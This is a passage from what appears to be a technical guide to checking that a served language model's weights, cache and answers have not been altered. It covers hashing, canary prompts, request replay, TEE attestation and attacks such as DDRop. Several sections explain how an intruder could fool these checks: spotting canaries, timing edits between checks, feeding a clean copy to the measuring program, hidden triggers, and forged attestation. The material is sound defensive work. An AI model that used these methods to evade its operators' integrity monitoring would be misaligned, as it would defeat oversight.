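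Random errors were harder to repair in language models. With 6% of the bits wrong, the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.9% to 51.9% despite the protection. The paper's main result, accuracy within about one percentage point at error rates of up to 12%, comes mainly from image models. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the lower scores to storing some of the check bits inside the protected layers, where the same errors could affect them.

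The method also has limited room for check bits. It can protect at most about 48% of a model when it covers the top three bits of each weight, and the same formula gives about 41% for the four bits used with language models. Models with 4-bit weights don't have enough spare space. The hardware version can flag an error while the chip is loading weights, but software has to correct it.

SANAI could help against Rowhammer and failing memory, but it doesn't replace a full hash. It leaves much of the model unprotected, and its tests covered flipped bits, not a deliberate edit to a whole matrix. Operators who use it should make the memory baseline after adding the check bits, because adding them changes the weights.

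### Checking a random sample of layers

A device with too little secure memory for the whole model can check a few layers at a time. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for phones and similar devices. Before the device ships, the manufacturer adjusts each layer slightly so that certain inputs make it produce a secret pattern, called a watermark. While the model is in use, software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor isolated from the rest of the system, regularly checks the watermarks of randomly chosen layers. This slowed token generation by 8 to 9% on average.

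AttestLLM is meant to stop people from running unauthorised models on a manufacturer's device. In one test, the researchers retrained four of a model's 32 layers, and all four failed the check. But a watermark depends on a layer's output for particular secret inputs, not on the layer's exact bytes. As the earlier 2-by-2 example showed, a rank-one edit can leave the output unchanged for some inputs. If the secret inputs were among them, the edited layer might still pass.

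The method also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, because it relies on the system to report which memory holds the weights and whether anything has modified it. It therefore can't be relied on to detect changes made by an intruder who controls the operating system, which is one of the main threats to a server.

The sampling itself would work just as well with hashes. If someone has altered t of a model's N layers and each round checks k of them, the chance that r rounds all miss the change is:

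(C(N − t, k) / C(N, k))^r

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from N. If one of 32 layers has been altered and each round checks four, each round has a 28 in 32 chance of missing it, or 87.5%.

| Rounds | Chance of missing one altered layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 35 | 0.9% |

The chance of a miss falls below 1% only after 35 rounds. AttestLLM runs a round after every 100 tokens by default, so the model would produce 3,500 tokens in that time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the chance of a miss falls to about 0.4% after ten rounds because four layers are altered, whereas an edit such as ROME changes only one.

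An operator could instead check the layers in a shuffled order, without repeating any until all 32 have been checked. Eight rounds would then be certain to find an altered layer that stayed altered. However, an intruder who could see which layers had already been checked would know which ones were safe to change until the next cycle. Adding a few random repeats would remove the intruder's certainty.

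Sampling smaller pieces is less effective against a small change. If someone alters one block out of 17,500 and each round checks a random 1% of the blocks, it takes 459 rounds to have a 99% chance of finding the change. Since a full check takes only seconds on a large server, sampling saves little time there.

### How often to check

A check can find only changes that are present when it reads the affected weights. If a change lasts two minutes and could start at any time, an instantaneous full check every ten minutes has a 20% chance of catching it. A full check every two minutes would always catch it. Checking four random layers out of 32 every ten minutes would catch a two-minute change to one layer only 2.5% of the time.

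An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid detection by making the change just after one check and undoing it before the next. Random timing prevents this. If checks could happen at any moment but averaged one every ten minutes, the chance of catching a two-minute change would fall slightly, to 18%.

A real scan also takes time and, like a file hash, can miss a change to data it has already read. A clean result therefore means only that each tensor matched when the program read it, so the log should record the time of each read.

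The only way to close the gap completely is to check data every time the hardware uses it. *SILK* (2026) proposes this for AI chips that run models with low-bit weights. It protects the weights, the intermediate results and the cache of earlier tokens with short codes that depend on a secret key. Checking the data in smaller pieces requires storing and moving more codes, but with larger pieces the chip may start calculating before it has verified all the data, so it has to hold back the results until the check finishes.

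### Checking the cache of earlier tokens

The key-value cache has no approved version to compare it against, but servers often reuse parts of it. When many requests begin with the same system prompt, vLLM processes that text once and stores the results in blocks, typically of 16 tokens each. Later requests read the same blocks, which are not supposed to change once full.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, tested what happens when one bit in a shared block flips. They flipped the bits with software rather than Rowhammer. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a BF16 number, the answers almost always stayed fluent, but many changed. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests, and requests that started with different text were unaffected.

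Yamamoto and Matsuura's solution computes a SHA-256 hash when a block is complete and checks it each time a request reuses the block. If the hash doesn't match, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 flips in their test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests.

They found no measurable slowdown, but the test conditions were favorable. The requests shared only about 100 tokens of text, and the server took around nine seconds to generate a 128-token answer, so a short delay would have been hard to detect. The test machine's CPU and GPU also shared the same memory. On most servers, the software would have to copy each block out of GPU memory first.

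For the 8-billion-parameter model in the test, a block takes up 2.25 mebibytes. A 1,600-token system prompt would fill 100 blocks, or about 236 megabytes. For every request, at the speeds used earlier, copying the blocks would take 5 milliseconds and hashing them on one CPU core would take nearly half a second. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest using a faster hash and computing the hash on the GPU, either of which would reduce the delay.

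The check leaves a short gap between verifying a block and using it, and another between filling a new block and recording its hash. The researchers sent the vLLM maintainers a patch in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Their decision is understandable, since nobody has yet shown a Rowhammer attack that reaches a chosen shared block. Still, operators can't assume that vLLM includes this protection.

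A matching hash shows only that a block hasn't changed since the server computed it. If the weights were already altered then, the block contains the altered model's results but still passes the check. An operator who restores the correct weights should therefore clear the cache as well. SGLang does this by default after a weight update, but it can't if the operator has paused requests "in place", because those requests still need their cached data. For that case, SGLang has an optional setting to report which version of the weights produced the cached results used for each prompt.

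## Testing a running model by its answers

Customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to a hosted service, can't read the server's memory. They can still test the model's answers with canary prompts, which are fixed test inputs with expected outputs. The tester records a trusted copy's response to each prompt, sends the same prompts to the running model at intervals, and compares the results.

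Operators who can hash the weights in memory still have good reason to run these tests. Answers also depend on other parts of the system that a hash of the weights doesn't cover, including program code, settings, the system prompt and safety filters. In the GPUBreach study, the attack altered library code and left every weight intact, and a handful of test images would have exposed the change.

Problems outside the weights also occur in commercial services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered X users under a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went undetected for weeks, even though some answers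 to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Recording the expected answers

The baseline answers, like the hashes for a memory check, should come from a verified model on an isolated machine. That model needs the same system prompt, settings and software as the production server. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose different settings, usually without documenting them, so an outsider who compares a service with a single reference copy can mistake different settings for a different model. An operator testing their own server knows the settings and can match them.

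Customers who don't have the weights can use the service's earlier answers as the baseline. This can reveal later changes, but not any made before they collected those answers.

Canary prompts should reach the model by the same route as customers' requests, because a prompt sent straight to the serving process could bypass an altered filter or system prompt. After an authorised update, the operator has to record the reference answers again.

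### Why an unmodified model gives different answers

The simplest test is to check for an exact text match, but an unmodified model often fails it. Models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes the deliberate randomness, but rounding differences can still change which token that is.

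Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers can change with the type of GPU, the software version, the way the model is split between GPUs, and the number of customers' requests the server processes together in a batch. Adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

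One solution is deterministic inference, which uses GPU code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, software and GPU type also stay the same, the results match exactly and the tester can treat any difference as a change. Alternatively, the tester can allow for some variation by running the canaries many times on trusted copies, measuring how much the results vary, and setting the alarm threshold above that range.

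The threshold depends on which setups the tester accepts as normal. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software caused differences about as large as those caused by storing the key-value cache in 8 bits. They left Hugging Face out of their main baseline because including it would have hidden changes of that size. An operator with several types of GPU can avoid the same problem by keeping a separate baseline for each type.

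### Comparing text or probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal changes that don't show up in the text. Suppose the trusted copy gives "Paris" a 90% probability as the next token and the running model gives it 80%. At temperature zero, both models answer "Paris", but the probabilities differ by far more than rounding would normally cause.

In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. The method collects ten responses from each version of the model, averages each token's log probability, and calculates:

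S = average of |a − b| over all the tokens

Here, a and b are a token's averages before and after. If two tokens average −0.10 and −2.40 before, and −0.22 and −1.70 after, S is (0.12 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.41. To check whether 0.41 is unusual, the software repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups and recalculates S. If S is almost never as high as 0.41 for the random groups, the model or something around it has probably changed.

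When an API returns only text, the tester can compare many samples instead. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two models and counted how often pairs of answers had the same token in the same position. If the two models are the same, an answer from one should match an answer from the other about as often as two answers from one model match each other. The test detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials, but it was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial Llama services, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

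Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 slightly modified models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a modified model a higher score than an unmodified one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
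| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The methods differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy, because the uncertainty ranges of the top two overlap. All three methods struggled with small LoRA changes, which alter the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) does.

The team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each one model from one provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter service returned log probabilities. This limit matters less to operators testing their own servers, because they can usually turn log probabilities on.

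### Choosing sensitive prompts

An easy question makes a poor canary, because the model would probably still answer it correctly after a small change. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) addressed this problem for image classifiers. A small change to the weights moves the boundaries between a classifier's categories, so images close to a boundary are the most likely to get a new label. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, tampering changed the labels of fewer than 2% of ordinary images, but of up to 86% of the images placed near a boundary. Later work on classifiers, including *SDBF*, reports that choosing inputs by their closeness to a boundary works better than choosing them by earlier measures of sensitivity.

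Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, rounding differences make the unmodified model alternate between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

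If a model is equally likely to output either of two tokens, three samples will all match 25% of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. With five prompts and three samples of each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The next best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of these in its public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

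Someone who has the original weights can use them to search for prompts whose answers are stable on the original model but would shift sharply if the weights changed. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *RESF*, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on data meant to plant a hidden behaviour. After only ten training steps, one prompt detected the change about 38% of the time and five prompts detected it 98.8% of the time. Each prompt could need up to 100 queries.

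These prompts look like gibberish, so an intruder could recognise them and answer them from an unmodified copy of the model. A fixed canary such as "x" is even easier to recognise. Hu and colleagues made the gibberish prompts less conspicuous by scattering their pieces through ordinary text. Operators can make evasion harder by keeping the prompts secret, drawing them from a large pool and sending them at random times from ordinary-looking accounts.

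### Replaying customers' requests

The operator can also avoid recognisable prompts by checking real requests after the server has answered them. The operator runs a sample of requests and answers through a trusted copy of the model, which can process a finished answer several times faster than a server can generate one. The server can't treat the tested requests differently if the operator chooses them afterwards.

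Karvonen and colleagues make this work for randomly sampled answers by recording the seed, the number that determines the server's random choices. Given the same seed and preceding text, a trusted copy picks the same token more than 98% of the time. When the choices differ, the method measures how much lower the server's token scored than the trusted copy's choice. It detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but detecting an 8-bit key-value cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

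At temperature zero, customers can do this without a seed for any open model. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Values from inside the model provide more evidence per token, if the server records them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to store a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms across several GPU types. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that TOPLOC's single threshold misses small changes such as quantization. They also argue that a matching fingerprint doesn't prove the model generated the text, since a server could compute fingerprints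 for text from any source.

While training a model, *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check answers from computers its organisers didn't control. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and the computers' owners couldn't predict which answers the organisers would check. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would give much stronger guarantees, but Ong and colleagues estimate one such system would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer.

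### Using a test prompt to find flipped bits

An operator who can read the model's internal results can use a fixed prompt to look for memory faults. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) send a test input through the model and compare the last layer's output with a stored copy. They ran 500,000 trials per model, flipping a single random bit in each. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the test ran after every customer request.

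| Length of test input | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

Longer inputs probably help because a tiny difference has more chances to survive rounding. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of the weights, and Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe because they didn't noticeably worsen the model's general ability to predict text. That is reasonable for random faults, but a deliberate change to a few answers might not noticeably affect a general score. The test requires an exact match, so the server has to run it under deterministic conditions.

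Internal values can also help detect deliberate changes. *CANARY* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning altered a model's internal values before it altered the answers. Its method detected fine-tuning when only 1% of the training data was harmful, while tests based on outputs needed at least 7.5 times as much harmful data.

### How many prompts are enough

If a change affects a share q of the possible test prompts, the chance that n independent prompts will reveal it is:

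1 − (1 − q)^n

The term (1 − q) is the chance that one prompt misses the change, so (1 − q)^n is the chance that they all do. If a change affects 0.1% of prompts, the chance that 500 prompts all miss it is 0.999^500, or about 61%, which leaves only a 39% chance of finding it.

| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 500 prompts find the change | Prompts needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 44 |
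| 1% | 99.3% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 46,050 |

The prompts have to be independent. Five hundred versions of the same question would probably all pass or all fail, and repeating the same 500 prompts every hour would keep missing a change that affected none of them. With 500 new prompts an hour, the chance of finding the change in the 0.1% example would rise to 99.3% after ten hours.

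The value of q also depends on the test. A change could alter the wording of 0.1% of answers but measurably shift the probabilities in many more. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that the same kind of quantization was easier or harder to detect depending on the prompt and the model.

Adding prompts also makes false alarms more likely. If harmless variation makes each prompt fail 0.1% of the time, a set of 500 will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of runs. The operator can rerun any failed prompt several times on both the server and the trusted copy before treating the failure as an incident.

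Sometimes only some of the requests reach an altered model. Anthropic's 2025 bugs, for instance, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the approximate number of prompts needed in such cases as:

ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here, δ is the acceptable chance of missing the change and ε is the share of requests that reach the altered model. Suppose one of eight servers is altered, the change affects 10% of prompts, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of missing it. Testing through the shared address would take about 370 prompts. Sending 46 prompts directly to each server would take about the same total and also identify the altered server.

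### Why a pass does not prove that the weights match

A change can be designed to act only when a request contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. If no canary contains the trigger, q is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of detection, however many canaries the operator sends. Guessing the trigger isn't practical. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, for example, allows more than 10^25 five-token phrases.

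How well a trigger stays hidden depends on how someone added it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, which is why Hu and colleagues could detect planted behaviours without knowing the triggers. Altered serving code may leave no such trace, because it could replace an answer only when the trigger appears and leave all other answers and their token probabilities unchanged.

The ROME edits described earlier fall somewhere in between. They leave the answers to some inputs unchanged, but the edited Llama model in *EditRisk-Bench* kept only 42% of its earlier answers to unrelated questions. If an operator's canaries resembled those questions and the results were independent, five canaries would have about a 99% chance of revealing the edit. A more precise edit would be harder to find. The 290 modified models in the log-probability study included ones changed by fine-tuning, pruning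 and random noise, but none edited with ROME, so the study's accuracy figures may not apply to ROME edits.

Different weights can also produce the same answers without any trigger. When Le Merrer and Trédan set the smallest weights in a classifier to zero, its accuracy on 10,000 test images didn't change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to check unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is running the right model. A pass means only that the test found no difference on the samples it used.

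## Establishing that the check itself can be trusted

A hash of the weights in memory is only as reliable as the program that computes it. An intruder who has altered a model may also control the server, and could make the program send an old result instead of computing a new one. The intruder could also leave the program unchanged but have it read a clean copy of the weights while the model runs on an altered one.

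The ROME edit described earlier changes one matrix in Llama 3 8B, so the intruder needs a clean copy of only that matrix, about 117 megabytes. If the measuring program received this copy whenever it tried to read the matrix, every hash would match the baseline.

Whoever is checking the server can prevent the reuse of old results by sending a new random number, called a nonce, with each request. The measuring program has to hash the nonce together with the weights, so an old hash won't match. But a program reading the clean copy would still produce the correct hash. The checker therefore also needs evidence of which program computed the hash and what it read.

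### Where the measuring program can run

The table compares five places for the program. The hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines (VMs) on one server.

| Location | What the program can read | Who could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|
| Serving process | All the weights it uses, in CPU and GPU memory | Any code in the process, or anyone who controls the kernel or GPU driver |
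| Host kernel | All main memory, and GPU memory through the driver | Anyone who controls the kernel, the hypervisor or the firmware |
| Hypervisor | A VM's main memory, unless hardware protects it, but not usually the memory of a GPU assigned to the VM | Anyone who controls the hypervisor or firmware, including a cloud provider |
| DPU | Main memory that the IOMMU lets it reach, and possibly GPU memory | Anyone who controls the DPU, or a host intruder who misleads it about where the weights are |
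| TEE | Its own memory, and the memory of a GPU attached in confidential mode | Code inside the TEE, or anyone who can break its protection |

The serving process is the simplest place to run the check because it already has the weights' memory locations. But the malicious library in the Stealthium demonstration also ran there, and such a library could alter a measuring program as easily as it altered the weights.

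Moving the checking program to the kernel or hypervisor separates it from hostile code in the serving process, but the program then has to get the address of each matrix from that process, because GPU memory doesn't label its contents. A compromised process could supply the addresses of a clean copy instead of the matrices in use.

A DPU can keep measuring after an intruder takes over the host, but the secure boot bypass on the BlueField-3 shows that an intruder might take over the DPU too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how a server can verify the firmware on the BlueField-3 and several ConnectX network cards. An operator who relies on a DPU should verify its firmware this way and ask NVIDIA whether this check would reveal the bypass.

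On current servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the VM's memory and restrict what the hypervisor can do to it. They also support attestation, which gives an outsider evidence of what software started inside the VM.

### How attestation works

A typical attestation has five steps:

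1. Before the confidential VM starts, trusted firmware hashes its initial contents. The result is the launch measurement.
2. The person or service checking the VM, called the verifier, sends a nonce.
3. The processor puts the launch measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key that software in the VM can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and follows a chain of certificates back to the processor's manufacturer.
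5. The verifier compares the launch measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.

Without the last step, a valid report shows only that a genuine processor measured something. Operators can calculate the expected value in advance from the approved VM image. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, lists sev-snp-measure, a tool that does this.

TDX also has registers that software can add to after the VM starts. Each addition replaces the old value, R, with a hash of R joined to the new measurement, m:

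R′ = H(R ‖ m)

Software can't set the register to an arbitrary value, so if a startup program records each library before running it, a malicious library can't later remove its own entry.

### What CPU and GPU reports cover

The GPU produces a separate report. Intel's documentation describes a check with two independent verifiers. Intel Trust Authority verifies the TDX report, and NVIDIA's attestation service compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for approved versions.

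| Measurement | What it covers | When it takes place | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX or SEV-SNP launch measurement | The VM's initial contents | Before the VM starts | Not normally, because the VM loads them later |
| TDX runtime registers | Whatever software in the VM adds | When the software adds it | Only if the software hashes them |
| NVIDIA GPU measurements | Firmware and hardware settings | As the GPU starts and loads its firmware | No |

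NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verification tools can return, and none of them concerns model weights. The results cover the report's signature, certificates and nonce, the driver and startup firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. Another result shows whether the "runtime measurements" match NVIDIA's reference values, which could easily be mistaken for a check of the running model.

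The GPU's report doesn't cover all of NVIDIA's own software either. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures its startup firmware, its fuses (settings fixed in the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. It doesn't measure the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

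The operator therefore has to cover the driver on the CPU side, for example with IMA or dm-verity. dm-verity works like the fs-verity feature described earlier, but covers a whole disk rather than one file. If the VM's launch measurement includes the top hash of the disk's hash tree, the measurement covers everything on the disk. That disk can hold the driver, the serving software and the model file, so this method can tie the approved file to the attestation. It still doesn't cover the copy of the weights in GPU memory.

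### What can change after an attested start

Suppose a confidential VM passes attestation at midnight and loads its weights at 00:05, and a plugin inside the VM alters them at 03:00. At 06:00, the verifier sends a new nonce and receives a newly signed report. The report still contains the launch measurement from midnight, so it passes. The nonce shows that the processor signed the report recently, but it doesn't make the processor measure the VM again.

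Memory isolation limits what could have happened during those six hours. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). A GPU in this mode blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory, according to the technical slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*. Alibaba Cloud says that the GPU also stops other GPUs from accessing its memory directly, and that only encrypted data passes between the CPU and GPU.

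These protections affect the four routes to a memory-only change differently:

- Code inside the serving process can still alter the weights, because it runs inside the protected VM.
- Programs outside the VM, including the hypervisor, can't write to the VM's protected memory or the GPU's. A program inside the VM might still do so if it has enough privilege.
- A network card can't write to protected memory, which should block a change like the one in the Eclypsium demonstration.
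- Memory faults can still happen, so the operator still needs ECC. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode that gives each confidential VM a whole GPU, which keeps another customer's Rowhammer program off it.

Attestation's launch measurement identifies the software that started, and isolation keeps outside software away from the weights. If the startup software verified the model file before loading it, the weights should stay as loaded unless the approved software has a flaw or runs unmeasured code. A server that lets users install Python plugins while it is running can run unmeasured code, so attestation and isolation aren't enough to show that its weights are unchanged.

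### Adding a hash of the weights to a report

A more direct method is to hash the weights while the model is running and have the processor sign the result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes combining GPU hashing with TDX attestation in this way. TDX and SEV-SNP reports both have a 64-byte field for data from software in the VM, which is large enough for a SHA-256 hash. One way to use it would be:

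1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. A measuring program in the VM hashes the weights in GPU memory.
3. The program hashes the result together with the nonce, and asks the processor to include this second hash in a signed report.
4. The program sends the report and the hash of the weights to the verifier.
5. The verifier repeats the calculation in step 3, then compares the hash of the weights with the memory baseline.

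The launch measurement in the same report shows which measuring program the VM started with, provided it covers the program's files. If the launch measurement doesn't match the expected value, the verifier should disregard the hash of the weights, even if that hash matches the baseline, because an unknown program may have produced it.

The processor signs whatever hash the measuring program supplies without checking it against GPU memory, so hostile code that took over the program after startup could get a false result signed. The operator should therefore run the measuring program under a separate account from the serving process and allow only measured code to run in the VM. The verifier also needs the GPU's report to confirm that the program read the weights from a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

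The Intel paper lists GPU hashing and PyTorch support as available, but describes hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities. These depend on TDX Connect, an extension that creates a secure direct connection between a confidential VM and a device. NVIDIA's confidential mode already encrypts data on its way to the GPU, so an operator could build something similar on a Hopper server, but they would have to write and test the measuring program themselves.

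Even a correctly signed hash shows only that the approved weights were in the memory the program read. A compromised serving process could keep those weights for the check and use others to answer requests. To rule this out, the verifier has to check the model's calculations.

### Checking the GPU's calculations from a TEE

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that does this for part of a language model. A program in a TDX VM sends calculations to the GPU and checks the results before using them. The system treats the GPU and its software as untrusted, so it doesn't need a GPU with a confidential mode.

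VeriAttn builds on Freivalds' algorithm, a 1977 method for checking a matrix multiplication without repeating it. In the earlier 2-by-2 ROME example, the approved matrix, W, has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The TEE generates a secret random vector, such as r = (1, 2), and calculates rW = (2, 7) once. For any input x, multiplying r by the correct output gives the same number as multiplying (2, 7) by x.

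| Input | Expected number | From W's output | From the edited matrix's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The edited matrix fails the check on the first input but passes on the second, which the edit doesn't affect. For the much larger Llama 3 8B matrix, the check needs about 18,000 multiplications per token, compared with 59 million for the full calculation.

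The vector r has to stay secret. If hostile software on the GPU obtained r, it could return (0, 1) for the first input instead of the correct (2, 0), and the check would still give 2.

Rounding prevents an exact comparison on a real GPU, so VeriAttn draws r from a normal distribution and accepts small differences. If ε is the tolerance and σ is the size of the error in the worst row, the chance that a wrong result passes τ independent checks is at most:

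(2Φ(ε/σ) − 1)^τ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. An error ten times the tolerance has about an 8% chance of passing one check. The paper's tests use ten checks, and the chance of that error passing all ten is about one in 100 billion. An error equal to the tolerance has a 2% chance of passing all ten.

Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token influences the next calculation. It includes exponentials, which Freivalds' algorithm can't check, so VeriAttn uses the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Suppose two scores are 1 and 2, so the GPU should return e¹ and e². The TEE picks secret whole numbers, such as 3 and 1, and checks that the logarithm of (e¹)³ × (e²)¹ is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. If the GPU returned e^1.1 and e^1.9, the errors would cancel in a plain sum of the exponents, but the secret numbers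 would make the result 5.2.

The table shows the overhead of the checks on Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters. The weighted sums use the exponentials to combine information from earlier tokens.

| Stage | Result | Time to check | Time to recalculate in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 6,000-token prompt | Exponentials | 0.12 s | 2.34 s |
| Reading a 6,000-token prompt | Weighted sums | 0.036 s | 0.41 s |
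| Generating a token with 10,000 in the cache | Exponentials | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms |
| Generating a token with 10,000 in the cache | Weighted sums | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms |

For each of the four checks, Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with corrupted results and 1,000 with clean ones. VeriAttn detected every corruption and raised no false alarms. Each corrupted value was off by at least 1%, so the trials provide little evidence about how well it detects much smaller errors.

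With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than an earlier method that calculates the exponentials in the TEE. It was 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE. Both alternatives are also slow, so these figures don't show how much slower a verified server would be than an ordinary GPU server. The tests handled one request at a time, whereas commercial servers process many together.

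VeriAttn's new checks cover only attention, which combines values the model has already calculated and uses no stored weights. The weights are used in the layers before and after attention. Chen and colleagues suggest checking those layers with the earlier method, which also uses Freivalds' algorithm. A ROME edit changes one of those layers, so the attention checks alone would miss it. The earlier method could detect the edit if the TEE prepared the expected values from the approved weights.

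### DDRop and other attacks on TEEs

VeriAttn assumes that nobody can break the TEE's isolation. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) broke it with a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and a memory module. The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current.

The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board, whose parts cost $159. They must also control the server's startup firmware and either its operating system or its hypervisor. The rest of the attack takes place in software. A data-centre technician or someone who handled the server during delivery could have the necessary access.

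DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, which is the guarantee that memory holds the latest data written to it. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory but omit this guarantee so that they can protect the large amounts of memory in cloud servers. Old data still decrypts correctly, so the encryption hardware doesn't detect that it is out of date.

On TDX, the researchers switched another customer's confidential VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original data, all without changing the VM's attestation status. They also gave their own VM the launch measurement of a legitimate one, so it could pass attestation while running any software they chose. That software could be a fake measuring program that always sends the approved hash.

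According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack had a more limited effect on SEV-SNP.

The available mitigations are partial. TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode that would stop one VM from tampering with another's memory. This mode blocks the debug-mode attack but doesn't prevent the forged launch measurement. The flaw is in the hardware, so no simple software patch can fix it. Intel and AMD both say physical attacks fall outside their threat models, which define the attacks a product is meant to resist.

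AMD took the same position on TEE.fail, an earlier attack that recorded data travelling between the processor and memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker could use it to extract cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix.

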